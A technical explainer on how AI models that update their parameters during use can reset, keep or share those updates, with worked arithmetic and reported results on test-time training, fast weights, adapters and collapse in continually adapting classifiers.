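# Resetting, keeping or pooling the parameters a model updates during use

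## What a model can change during use, and the choices to be made

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network, a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. The developer usually then freezes the weights and serves the same ones to everybody, so one conversation doesn't change the model used in the next.

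Some systems keep changing part of their parameters while people use them, perhaps to absorb a document too long to fit in their context or to improve at a job they do every day. The operator has to decide how long each change lasts and whose answers it can affect, because the same code can produce an update that is discarded at the end of a page or one that affects every customer.

### Base weights, context and adapted state

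*Base weights* are the parameters that are fixed in training, before deployment, and shared by all users. Most networks have no other parameters. Irie and Gershman (2025) describe the weights of a conventional network as immutable once training ends, in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*.

The *context window* holds the text the model can see when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. This text affects the answer without changing the model's weights. The model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a key-value cache, but these are discarded when the text is removed. Context takes effect immediately, and anyone can read it. Long contexts take a lot of memory and computation, because the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the work of comparing every token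 with every earlier one grows with the square of that length.

*Adapted state* means any parameters that the system changes while in use, together with the optimizer values it needs to go on changing them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires feedback, meaning that information from use must trigger an update to some store that the running system then reuses. This excludes a cache that simply fills up as the model reads. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because Irie and Gershman show that if the softmax, a normalizing step, is removed from the attention calculation, the growing cache can be replaced by a single fixed-size matrix with identical outputs, and that matrix can also be considered a set of changing weights. Whether anything persists after the text is gone matters more to a deployer than which label applies.

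A model can't always use information in its weights as well as information in its context window. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented one-line facts, such as the registry code of a fictional wharf. Wang and colleagues trained each fact into the last feed-forward layer of an off-the-shelf model, removed the text and asked the model to recall the fact. Three sizes of the model answered correctly between 1.5% and 6.1% of the time, but were nearly perfect when the sentence stayed in the context window. Tagging each fact with an identifier during the update, and quoting the identifier in the question, raised the best score to 75.6%. Models specially trained for this kind of update may do much better, but Wang and colleagues deliberately left out such training.

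On longer jobs, whether it works better to update a model's weights or to keep examples in context depends on the task. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested one model on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. It succeeded 28.8% of the time with no adaptation, 37.0% when reinforcement learning updated its weights, 49.4% when it kept past attempts in context, and 51.6% with both. Self-distillation, another way of updating the weights, did slightly worse than no adaptation (27.1%). But Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found that self-distillation did far better when the task was to keep following a set of rules while a hostile user tried to talk the model out of them. It succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for examples in context and 27.2% for the unadapted model.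 No method did best in both studies, which is one reason to expect both kinds of system to be used.

### What one update does

Most updates are steps of gradient descent. The system first computes a loss, a number that says how wrong the model was. For text this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. It then works out the gradient, which says for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Finally it moves every parameter a small distance the other way. In symbols,

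W(t) = W(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(W(t−1); x(t)),

where W is the changing weights, x(t) the new input, ℓ the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Take a model with one parameter, w = 2, and a loss of (w − 3)². The gradient at that point is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves to 2.2 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. A real update does this to thousands or billions of parameters at once, and nothing in the procedure checks what else those parameters were doing.

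Gradient descent is only one possible rule, so it helps to write the update more generally:

state(t) = U(state(t−1), input(t)).

U stands for whatever the system does with each new input, and a reset puts the state back to state(0). Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the current state depends on every input since the last full reset, in the order they arrived, and on nothing before it. This holds only if the reset covers everything in the state. Many systems use Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients for each parameter and uses them to compute the next step. If an engineer restores the weights but leaves those averages in place, old inputs still influence the next update.

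The same scheme is also used outside language, in robotics. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes robots that write recent experience into temporary weights and later discard those weights. One of the robots learns from 8,000 time steps of history.

### Adapters and fast weights

The parameters that change during use can be part of the original model or added to it. Wang and colleagues changed an existing layer, so the operator must keep a clean copy to reset it. A common alternative is an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters that the system trains while the base weights stay frozen. The standard kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which contains about 16.8 million numbers, the thin matrices are 4,096 by r and r by 4,096. With r = 32, the value Mirtaheri and colleagues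 used, the pair contains 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. One of the two normally starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until it is trained. Deleting a trained adapter restores the original model exactly. Fallah and colleagues show how a live service can use LoRA. One processor answers users while another trains an adapter on the stored exchanges, and the server loads each new version while it runs.

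*Fast weights* are adapted state built into the architecture, which the model updates as it reads each piece of text. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed networks whose effective weights were the product of a slow part and a fast, context-dependent part. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut added together two sets of weights with different learning rates. Neither network learned how to change its fast weights. According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), no network learned this by gradient descent before 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber began training a slow network to compute the changes to a fast one. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) revived the idea as a third kind of memory, between a network's momentary activity and its lasting weights. The fast weights started each sequence at zero and shrank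 by 5% at every step. Later designs include test-time training layers, where the fast weights form a small model that trains on the text as it arrives. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) still treats the design of the update rule as an open problem.

Papers use the term "fast weights" differently. Wang and colleagues apply it to any layer they update temporarily. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), the "fast" weights are an optimized prompt rather than parameters.

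### Lifetime, scope and permitted inputs

A policy for adapted state consists of three choices. *Lifetime* is how long an update can affect outputs before a reset removes it. *Scope* is the set of users whose outputs it can affect. The third choice is which inputs may cause an update: everything the model reads, only what the user wrote, only attempts that passed a test, or only feedback a person has reviewed.

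| Policy | Lifetime | Scope | Inputs that typically cause updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset per sequence | One document or prompt | The person who sent it | All the text in the sequence |
| Keep for a session | One conversation | One user | The user's turns, sometimes the model's own answers |
| Carry across sessions | Until a scheduled or triggered reset, possibly never | Everyone served by that copy of the model | Whatever arrives, often after filtering |
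| Keep per user | As long as the user's adapter exists | One user, or one workplace | That user's conversations and corrections |
| Pool | Until the operator replaces or rolls back the shared model | All users | Selected conversations or feedback from many people |

The rows overlap. A personal assistant, for example, may carry state across sessions, which is a decision about lifetime, and also keep that state separate for each user, which is a decision about scope. How often the system updates is independent of lifetime. Niu and colleagues point out that a method can learn from a single observation and keep the result for months, or gather evidence over a long episode and then discard the result.

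The number of answers a bad update affects scales with how long it lasts multiplied by how many people share it. If a person sends 20 requests a day, a bad update affects at most 20 answers when the state resets every night, and about 7,300 when it stays in that person's adapter for a year. In a model shared by a million such people, it affects 20 million answers on the first day, although averaging over many users also dilutes each person's contribution.

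The choice of inputs tends to get less attention than the other two, and it can reverse the result. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, updated a four-billion-parameter model with the same rule on two diets. When it learned from human-written text, its loss on other human-written text fell by 0.168 nats. When it learned from text it had just generated, the loss rose by 1.231 nats. (A nat is the natural unit of this loss. One nat more means that the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times less probability.)

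### How small shifts add up

An invented example shows why lifetime matters even when each update looks harmless. Suppose an operator scores some behavior, say how readily the model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, and each update shifts the score by 0.01 on average, with a random spread (standard deviation) of 0.1. If the updates are independent, their averages add, while their spreads grow only with the square root of the number of updates:

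expected shift after n updates = 0.01 × n

spread after n updates = 0.1 × √n

In a single update, the noise is ten times the trend. If the noise follows a bell curve, 46% of updates move the score against the trend, and someone inspecting them one at a time would notice nothing wrong. After 100 updates, the expected shift and the spread are both 1, and about one run in six still ends below where it started. After 10,000 updates, the expected shift is 100 and the spread is only 10, so every run has drifted by roughly the same amount.

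If the state is reset every 100 updates, the score climbs from 0 to about 1 and drops back a hundred times over the same 10,000 updates. The worst of those cycles would probably end near 3.5, far below 100. Gradual forgetting has a similar effect. If the accumulated shift decays by 1% at each update, its expected value levels off at 1. Both methods leave the bias in the individual updates in place but give it less time to add up.

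The arithmetic assumes that updates are independent, that their average effect stays constant, and that nothing saturates. A rate of agreement cannot exceed 100%, so a real score would eventually flatten out. Later updates can also overwrite earlier ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model taught six sets of facts in turn retained only 19.3% of its recall of the first set after learning the other five. Mixing old material into each new round raised that to 84.8%. In such a system, simply adding up the effects of updates would overstate the lasting effect of an early one.

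Successive updates are not independent, which makes their errors more likely to accumulate. Fallah and colleagues reuse each stored exchange for up to 25 or 50 updates, so neighboring updates share much of their data and an unusual exchange pushes the parameters in the same direction many times. When a model learns from its own output, each update also alters the text that the next one will learn from. Luo and colleagues followed this loop for 128,000 tokens, updating the model every 1,024 tokens and testing it on human-written passages along the way. At the first point they measured, keeping one more update raised the loss on the next human-written passage by 0.006 nats. At the last point, it raised the loss by 0.113 nats, nearly twenty times as much. A linear extrapolation from the early measurements would have missed most of the damage. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the training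 text instead, over 98% of the harm disappeared.

The harm was concentrated in a few cases. Late in the stream, the average harm from learning from a passage was 0.75 nats, while the median was 0.006. The large failures occurred in 12 of 72 comparisons, all involving just four of the 24 generated texts. An operator who checks a handful of typical cases could easily miss them. Measuring how far the weights have moved isn't a reliable way to detect the harm either, because the model whose weights moved farthest in these experiments had learned from human text and improved.

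Resets reduce the damage from this loop, but they also remove useful learning. Returning the weights to their starting values every eight updates removed 94% of the damage in the smallest model Luo and colleagues tested, but the same schedule preserved only 44.1% of the benefit when the text was human-written. Resetting the weights also doesn't clear the context window, so degraded text that stays there continues to worsen predictions. In a separate test, reading such text without any updates raised the loss by 1.6 nats.

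## Erasing the updates after every sequence

Resetting after every sequence keeps a model's updates for the shortest time. The model updates its fast weights while it reads a document or prompt, uses them to answer, and returns them to fixed starting values before the next sequence. If the reset is complete, nothing the model learned from one person's text can affect another person's answers. Test-time training layers are designed to reset this way, and they may work badly otherwise, partly because of how developers train them.

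### Inside a test-time training layer

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes a new list to the next layer. In most models, some layers use attention, which relies on a key-value cache that grows with the text. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced attention with a small model that learns from the text, and called the result a test-time training (TTT) layer. The layer's memory of the text is the small model's weights, W, so it stays the same size however long the text gets.

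For each token, the layer multiplies the incoming list by three different matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q. The key and value make up a small exercise: given the key, produce the value. The layer takes one gradient step on the loss

ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²,

where f is the small model, and then outputs f(q; W) using the updated weights. This is the *inner loop*. Sun and colleagues tried both a single matrix and a two-layer network for f.

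The *outer loop*, which is the ordinary training of the whole network before deployment, makes what the inner loop stores useful for predicting text. The inner loop alone does not guarantee this. For each training sequence, the developer runs the inner loop from start to finish and measures how well the network predicted each next token. The developer then calculates how that result would have changed with different key, value and query matrices, learning rates or starting weights W₀, which requires taking gradients through the inner loop's own gradient steps. At deployment, W₀ and the three matrices become base weights, and the inner loop keeps running after the outer loop stops.

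Every sequence starts from the same W₀, so resetting the layer means copying W₀ back. Sun and colleagues learned W₀ instead of starting from zeros. In a model with 125 million parameters, this raised perplexity slightly, from 15.23 to 15.27. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) But their later improvements, which lowered perplexity to 11.09, did not train stably without a learned W₀.

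### One weight by hand

Suppose the small model is a single weight w, so f(k) = wk, and the loss is ½(wk − v)². (The ½ cancels the factor of two in the gradient.) The outer loop has set the starting value of w to 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the text supplies the key 1 with the value 1 twice in a row.

The gradient is (wk − v)k. At the first token this is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5, so the weight moves to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. At the second token the gradient is −0.45, and the weight moves to 0.595. For the query 1, the layer now outputs 0.595, which is closer to the right answer than the 0.5 it would have given at the start. When the sequence ends, the system sets the weight back to 0.5.

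Suppose the system skips the reset and the next text pairs the same key with the value 0. The first loss is 0.177, instead of the 0.125 it would have been after a reset. The gap between this weight and one that was reset starts at 0.095 and shrinks by a tenth with each update, so it takes 22 updates to fall below 0.01. The gap shrinks only because the second text uses the same key. If the key were always 0, the gradient would be zero and the weight would stay at 0.595. A real layer has many weights, and its keys point in many directions, so a new text may quickly overwrite some traces of the old one and never touch others.

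### Larger chunks and larger memories

Updating after every token is slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. Sun and colleagues therefore computed the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the same weights. In the example above, computing both gradients at the starting weight of 0.5 would make each of them −0.5, and the weight would end at 0.6 instead of 0.595. This approximation gets worse as the batch grows. Splitting one batch of 2,048 tokens into batches of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35.

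But batches of 16 tokens use modern hardware badly. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, while multiplying a weight matrix by a batch of b tokens involves at most b operations per byte. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier TTT layers often used less than 5% of a chip's capacity. Its method, large-chunk test-time training (LaCT), updates the fast weights only once per chunk of between 2,048 and a million tokens. This raised utilization to as much as 70% on an older chip, the A100. It also made much larger memories practical. Fast weights could make up 40% of a model's parameters, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs.

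Because the fast weights stay fixed within a large chunk and the update ignores the order of the tokens, LaCT adds ordinary attention over a short window to handle nearby text. Updates are rare, so each one can be more elaborate. LaCT can use momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients, and Muon, an optimizer that rescales each update to about the same size in every direction, regardless of the gradient's size. LaCT did worse on text than a method that updates at every token when it used a simple memory of the same size, but it did better with a larger, nonlinear memory and Muon. Zhang and colleagues tested language models of up to 3 billion parameters and adapted a 14-billion-parameter video generator.

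LaCT can fail on texts longer than those it trained on. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) compares 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens. LaCT found a passkey hidden in filler text every time at 2,000 tokens but only 3% of the time at 16,000. Its loss also rose sharply just past the training length on all six collections of long text. The paper attributes the problem to LaCT's use of one average momentum factor for the whole chunk. A model whose update rule kept separate learning-rate, momentum and decay factors for each token, while still updating in chunks, found the passkey 93.6% of the time at 16,000 tokens. Resetting after every sequence therefore doesn't guarantee stability within a long sequence, which also depends heavily on the update rule.

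In earlier designs, each layer has its own fast weights. The newest design, in *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lets all the layers read and write one shared pool, so a change made by a deep layer after one chunk can affect a shallow layer in the next. With the same total amount of memory, sharing raised the average score on a set of retrieval tests from 12.8% to 15.5% in a 124-million-parameter model, and from 25.7% to 27.9% in a 760-million-parameter one. The pool returns to its learned starting values between sequences. Otherwise, updates left over from one sequence could reach every layer during the next.

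### TTT-E2E

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, replaced the inner loop's key-value task with the model's ordinary next-token loss. In their method, TTT-E2E, the fast weights are ordinary feed-forward layers. The model reads a batch of about 1,000 tokens, with attention limited to roughly the last 8,000. It averages its prediction losses over the batch, takes one gradient step, and reads the next batch with the new weights. When the model is writing, it updates each time its output fills a batch.

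The step changes only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also contains a second, frozen feed-forward layer, which protects some of what the model learned before deployment. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers was enough to keep pace with full attention as texts got longer. Updating one or three wasn't enough, and updating twelve did about as well as six.

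The outer loop trains the starting weights to give a low loss *after* the updates. Tandon and colleagues show how much this helps, using a toy model without attention. Updating during use barely helped when they trained its starting weights in the usual way, as if the model would never change, but when they trained the starting weights for updating, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

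The largest TTT-E2E model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens. Its average loss on books was slightly lower than that of full attention at every length up to 128K tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two popular alternatives that use a fixed amount of compute per token, did worse relative to full attention as the text got longer. TTT-E2E processed a 128K-token prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention on an H100, but it trained 3.4 times slower at 8K tokens, the length at which most training takes place.

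Its clear weakness is exact recall. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The last column below is a calculation of how much of the text fits in the 8K attention window.

| Length of text | Full attention | 8K window, no updates | TTT-E2E | Share of text inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 100% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
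| 32K | 100% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 64K | 100% | 13% | 13% | 12.5% |
| 128K | 99% | 7% | 6% | 6.25% |

TTT-E2E found the passkey about as often as expected of a model that could see only the window. The fast weights improved its predictions of ordinary prose but not its recall of an arbitrary string. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant to the rest of the text. Someone who needs the exact account number from page 3 of a long contract would do better to keep the contract in a full attention window or use a search tool.

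### Why the learned starting values favor a reset

In training, every sequence begins at W₀. Tandon and colleagues discarded all documents shorter than 8K tokens from their main training set, because packing several into one sequence would have required resetting the weights at each boundary, which slowed training. The outer loop therefore never measured or optimized how well the model handles the opening of one text with weights left over from another.

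The starting weights are also specialized for the beginning of a text. Most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes from the early part of a text, and it is already present in the first 1K tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because the starting weights only have to suit the first batch, since updates will supply weights for later ones. By the same logic, the weights at the end of a novel suit whatever would have come next in that novel, which makes them a poor starting point for an unrelated document.

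The best evidence on unfamiliar states comes from Mamba and similar recurrent models, which also compress text into a state of fixed size and normally start each sequence from zeros. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) reports that the predictions of several of these models got much worse when texts ran past the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that the state had reached values that never occurred in training. To test this, they briefly continued training but started each sequence from the final state of a different sequence. After 500 steps of this, about 0.1% of the original training, a Mamba-2 model trained on 2K-token sequences could handle sequences of 128K tokens.

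These results support resetting a model that has only ever trained from a fixed start, but they also suggest that a little extra training can remove the need for a reset. Both conclusions are less certain for TTT layers, which change by gradient steps and may respond differently to an inherited state. A deployer who wants to skip the reset should first find out whether the model's training included states left by other texts. Testing this on a small, lightly trained prototype could be misleading, because the prototype might cope with a leftover state that the finished model could not handle. In one experiment with an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the failure appeared only after the model had trained on more than about 7.5 times as much data as the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb recommends for its size.

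### Training for one problem, then discarding the result

A system can also train at length on a single problem, answer it and throw the changes away. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. A few pairs are too little to train on, so Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) generated altered versions of them and trained the model on those before it answered. Tandon and colleagues report that AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, prompts a language model for easier, related problems and then trains on them with reinforcement learning. TTT-Discover, a method from 2026, applies reinforcement learning to a single research or engineering problem, where one excellent solution is worth more than many decent ones. A system can also train on the examples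 from its original training set that are most similar to the new problem.

With an adapter, the procedure is simple:

1. Attach a new adapter that has no effect yet.
2. Collect or generate practice material for this one problem.
3. Train the adapter on it.
4. Answer the problem.
5. Delete the adapter and its optimizer values.

The reset is easier to get right here than in a TTT layer, because there are no learned starting values to restore. The reason for resetting is also different. Tandon and colleagues explain that systems of this kind reset after each prediction because the test problems are independent. Benchmark problems are independent by construction, but a company's engineering problems often resemble each other. When they do, deleting the adapter discards skill that would have helped with the next problem. The operator also has to train again on every problem, which makes sense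 for a hard proof but much less for a routine email. Deleting the adapter leaves the practice material and the model's attempts on disk, and session logs that survive a reset can become training data later.

### What a complete reset must clear

Information from an old text can also persist outside the weights and optimizer values. Cai and colleagues define the complete state of their model as the fast weights, the master accumulators, the optimizer's buffers and the attention caches, but the "state size" they report counts only the fast weights. An engineer who used that number to budget memory or decide what to reset would miss the rest. Systems that wait for a full batch before updating also hold unprocessed tokens.

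| What to clear | Value after a complete reset | How a leftover would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fast weights | Learned starting values | Predictions differ from the first token |
| Master accumulators, to which the system adds each update | Learned starting values | The first chunk looks clean, then the old text's influence returns |
| Momentum and other optimizer values | Zero | The first chunk looks clean, then updates lean toward the old text |
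| Attention cache | Empty | The model may repeat details of the old text at once; the effect weakens as new text fills the window |
| Tokens or gradients waiting for a full batch | Empty | The first update mixes the two texts |

The accumulator is easy to overlook because the layers don't read it directly. In the image models that Cai and colleagues tested, the system adds each update to the accumulator and then makes a rescaled copy for the layers to use. If a reset restores only the copy, the model processes the first chunk correctly. At the first update, however, the system rebuilds the copy from the old accumulator, which brings back everything the model learned from the previous sequence. In their language models a chunk is 4,096 tokens long, so a check with a one-page prompt would miss the error.

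Leftover momentum can do more damage than leftover weights. If each step in the single-weight example follows the current gradient plus 0.9 times the previous step's momentum, then after the same two tokens the weight is 0.64 and the momentum is −0.9. Suppose the system now resets the weight to 0.5 but not the momentum. Even if the next text never uses this key, so that every new gradient is zero, the weight moves to 0.581 at the next update, then to 0.654, and eventually approaches 1.31. That is a total change of 0.81, compared with the 0.14 caused by the original text before the reset.

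Muon can make this worse, because it restores each update to a standard size even when the momentum behind it has shrunk. Cai and colleagues point out that a part of their shared memory that receives no new information can still change because of earlier momentum. Their method rescales the rows of the weight matrices after each update, which limits the weights' size but does not stop them from turning in the wrong direction.

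Some designs use part of the original model as fast weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the output matrices of the model's feed-forward blocks, starting from their pretrained values. The server needs a clean copy of these matrices for the reset and a separate working copy for each sequence it handles at the same time. Without separate working copies, one user's text will change another user's answers before any reset is due. If the fast weights are spread over several chips, the reset has to reach all of them.

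The direct way to find values left over from an earlier text is to run the same text twice, once on a freshly loaded model and once after another text and a reset, and compare the predictions token by token. The text should be long enough to trigger several updates. A few stale values could easily go unnoticed in the average loss, because even losing the whole memory can change it very little. When Cai and colleagues stopped all writing to the shared memory of their 124-million-parameter model, its average loss on books rose by only 0.008 nats.

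### What the policy gives up

Erasing the updates after every sequence prevents the model from building on experience. A user who corrects it on Monday has to correct it again on Tuesday, unless the correction is in the prompt. The loss is greatest when one input closely resembles the next, as in video or robotics. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot controller that improved much more when its operators never reset it.

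The system also repeats work. If ten people ask about the same 128K-token manual, the model has to read and learn from it ten times. A service could save the fast weights after the first reading and reload them for each question. The weights would then last as long as the saved file, and the operator would need a rule for deleting it.

Keeping sequences separate also takes memory. The 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E has 88 million fast weights. At two bytes each, these take up 176 megabytes for every sequence in progress, or 17.6 gigabytes for a hundred simultaneous users. The whole model takes up about 1.5 gigabytes.

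Resetting after every sequence limits exposure less as sequences get longer. A coding agent that works all day in one continuous context may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens before any reset, and a TTT-E2E model would train on its own output throughout. Tandon and colleagues tested this kind of training over 8K generated tokens. A separate language model assigned the text higher probability than text from the full-attention model, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. The damage that Luo and colleagues measured in a different system built up over 128,000 tokens, about sixteen times as many. An operator can force a reset partway through a long job, but the model then loses whatever it had learned about the job. A reset at the end of a sequence cannot prevent harmful answers that the changed model gives within that sequence.

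## Adapting through a long stream and deciding when to reset

When inputs stay similar for long stretches, as in video from a fixed camera, an operator may prefer to keep the adapted parameters for thousands of inputs instead of resetting them after each one. Most of the evidence on how long a system can safely go between resets comes from image classifiers, which researchers have run on streams of millions of images.

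### Early comparisons

In 2020, Yu Sun and colleagues trained a network both to name the object in a picture and to tell whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. During use, the system rotated each new picture itself, which supplied the correct answer for the rotation task, and trained on that task before naming the object. One version reset the weights after every picture. Another carried them forward, and it improved much more than the resetting version when successive pictures had the same kind of damage, such as noise or blur.

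In 2023 Renhao Wang, Sun and colleagues tried the same idea on video. Their network began each frame with the weights from the previous frame and trained on a short window of recent frames by filling in hidden parts of the images. This worked better than training in advance on the whole video, including future frames. Some forgetting helped because recent frames were more relevant than distant ones.

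### How a classifier trains itself into collapse

Rotated and partly hidden images come with correct answers. Many later methods do without such tasks and train the classifier on its own predictions. The best known, Tent (2021), lowers the entropy of each prediction,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts everything on one. Each update therefore makes the classifier surer of whatever it already favored. That helps if most of its guesses are right, but nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy.

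A two-picture example shows how the trouble can start. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative, with the probability of "cat" given by the logistic function of the score. It also adds one adjustable number, b, to every score. When b is 0, a cat scores 1 and a dog scores −0.5, so both answers are right. Raising the cat's score and lowering the dog's would both reduce entropy, but changing b moves the two scores together, and here the cat has the larger effect on the update. With a learning rate of 1, b rises by 0.08 at the first update and then by 0.10, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.22. After the fifth update the dog's score is 0.21, and the classifier calls it a cat. From then on, raising b reduces the entropy for both pictures.

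Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, worked out when errors of this kind keep growing. Their simplified classifier sorts numbers drawn from two bell curves, centered on 0 and 2, and keeps moving its estimate of each center toward the numbers it has assigned to that group. Suppose a share ε of the numbers it assigns to the lower group really belong to the upper one. If ε stays at 10%, the lower center drifts a tenth of the way toward the upper one, to 0.2, and stops. For the drift to continue, the error share has to exceed the fraction of the distance already covered:

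ε(t) > 1 − d(t−1)/D,

where D is the distance between the true centers and d is the distance still separating the drifting center from the upper one. A misplaced center tends to cause more wrong assignments, which raises ε, so the condition can go on holding. In a simulation, the researchers flipped 10% of the correct labels for the upper group at every step, and the two groups eventually merged.

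Real classifiers fail in a similar way. After 20 passes through a ten-class set of damaged photographs, a classifier adapted with a method called RoTTA labeled almost every animal "deer" and labeled vehicles "airplane". Classes that the original network represented similarly were most likely to merge. Hoang and colleagues consider such a collapse irreversible unless the operator restores the original weights.

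### Resetting on a timer

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark long enough to expose these failures. Each stream contains 7.5 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The images carry two kinds of damage at once, and one weakens as the other strengthens, much as fog might turn to rain. The researchers chose the mixtures so that an unadapted network would get roughly 34% right throughout the easy streams, 17% in the medium ones and 2% in the hard ones. Changes in accuracy over time therefore reflect the adaptation and not a run of difficult pictures. They count a model as collapsed once it does worse than the unadapted network, a broader test than whether it predicts only a few classes.

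The length of the stream changed how well several methods appeared to work. ETA, for example, lowers entropy as Tent does but skips images when the classifier is unsure or its prediction resembles earlier ones. On an older stream of 750,000 images, ETA looked stable, with 43.8% accuracy against 18.0% for the unadapted network. On the medium streams, which were ten times as long, ETA's accuracy averaged 1.1%, against 17.3% for the unadapted network.

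RDumb, the remedy that Press and colleagues proposed, runs ETA and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. That makes about 117 resets in a full stream. They chose the interval on kinds of damage that they had kept out of the main tests:

| Batches between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

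Resetting too often lowered accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late. ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 batches and then fell more slowly than it had risen, so resetting every 125 batches interrupted it while it was still improving. A method with a different learning speed would need its own measurement. The size of the weights doesn't help time the reset, because although it grows as these classifiers adapt, it grew dramatically only after accuracy had collapsed.

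Part of the benefit requires no lasting change to the model. These networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal values using an average and a spread saved from training. The system can recompute both from each incoming batch and then discard them. This alone raised accuracy from 1.5% to 6.8% on the hard streams, where RDumb reached 9.6%, and from 17.3% to 27.9% on the medium streams, where RDumb reached 38.9%. An operator comparing reset policies should include this option because it doesn't require any resets.

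### Resetting when predictions bunch together

A timer takes no account of how the model is doing. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, replaced it with a measure of how far the predictions have concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, the system does the following:

1. It averages the raw class scores over all the images in the batch and converts the average into probabilities, p̂(c).
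2. It computes the concentration score C = Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c), which is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, C runs from −6.9 when the probabilities are equal to 0 when one class has everything.
3. It compares C with M, a moving average of the scores from earlier batches.
4. If C is no higher than M, it updates the average, M ← μM + (1 − μ)C, and carries on. A typical value of μ is 0.995.
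5. If C is higher than M, it resets a share r of the layers, counting backward from the output, where r = 0.5 + 20 × (C − M), up to a maximum of 1. It then returns M to its starting value.

When the score is 0.01 above the average, the method resets the last 70% of the layers, and when it is 0.025 above, the method resets them all. Resetting starts at the output because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there and affects layers near the input later.

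A fluctuating number is above its own average about half the time, but the comparison in step 5 doesn't trigger constantly because M starts at −6.21, well above the usual scores, and sinks toward them. A reset happens when a rising score meets this falling threshold, so one will come eventually even if nothing is wrong. For example, if C stayed near −6.80 and fluctuated by 0.01, then with μ at 0.995 the threshold would be low enough for those fluctuations to reach it after about 810 batches. In the full method μ varies, because the system also runs the unadapted network on every batch and makes the average move more slowly when the two networks often disagree. Lim and colleagues argue that unnecessary resets do little harm, and in one test they found that a lower threshold, which caused more of them, improved accuracy.

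They compared the methods on the benchmark of Press and colleagues, averaging nine streams at each level:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.89% | 16.87% | 1.27% |
| ETA, no reset | 43.24% | 19.03% | 0.32% |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 batches | 49.47% | 39.42% | 9.77% |
| ETA, adaptive and selective reset | 51.20% | 41.88% | 17.10% |

On the hard streams, ETA without resets ended up not far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, which was worse than not adapting at all. Resetting on a timer made adaptation worthwhile, and the adaptive method nearly doubled the timer's accuracy to 17.10%, though the classifier was still wrong about five times out of six. On the easy and medium streams, where a classifier might be usable, replacing the timer with the adaptive method gained only about two percentage points.

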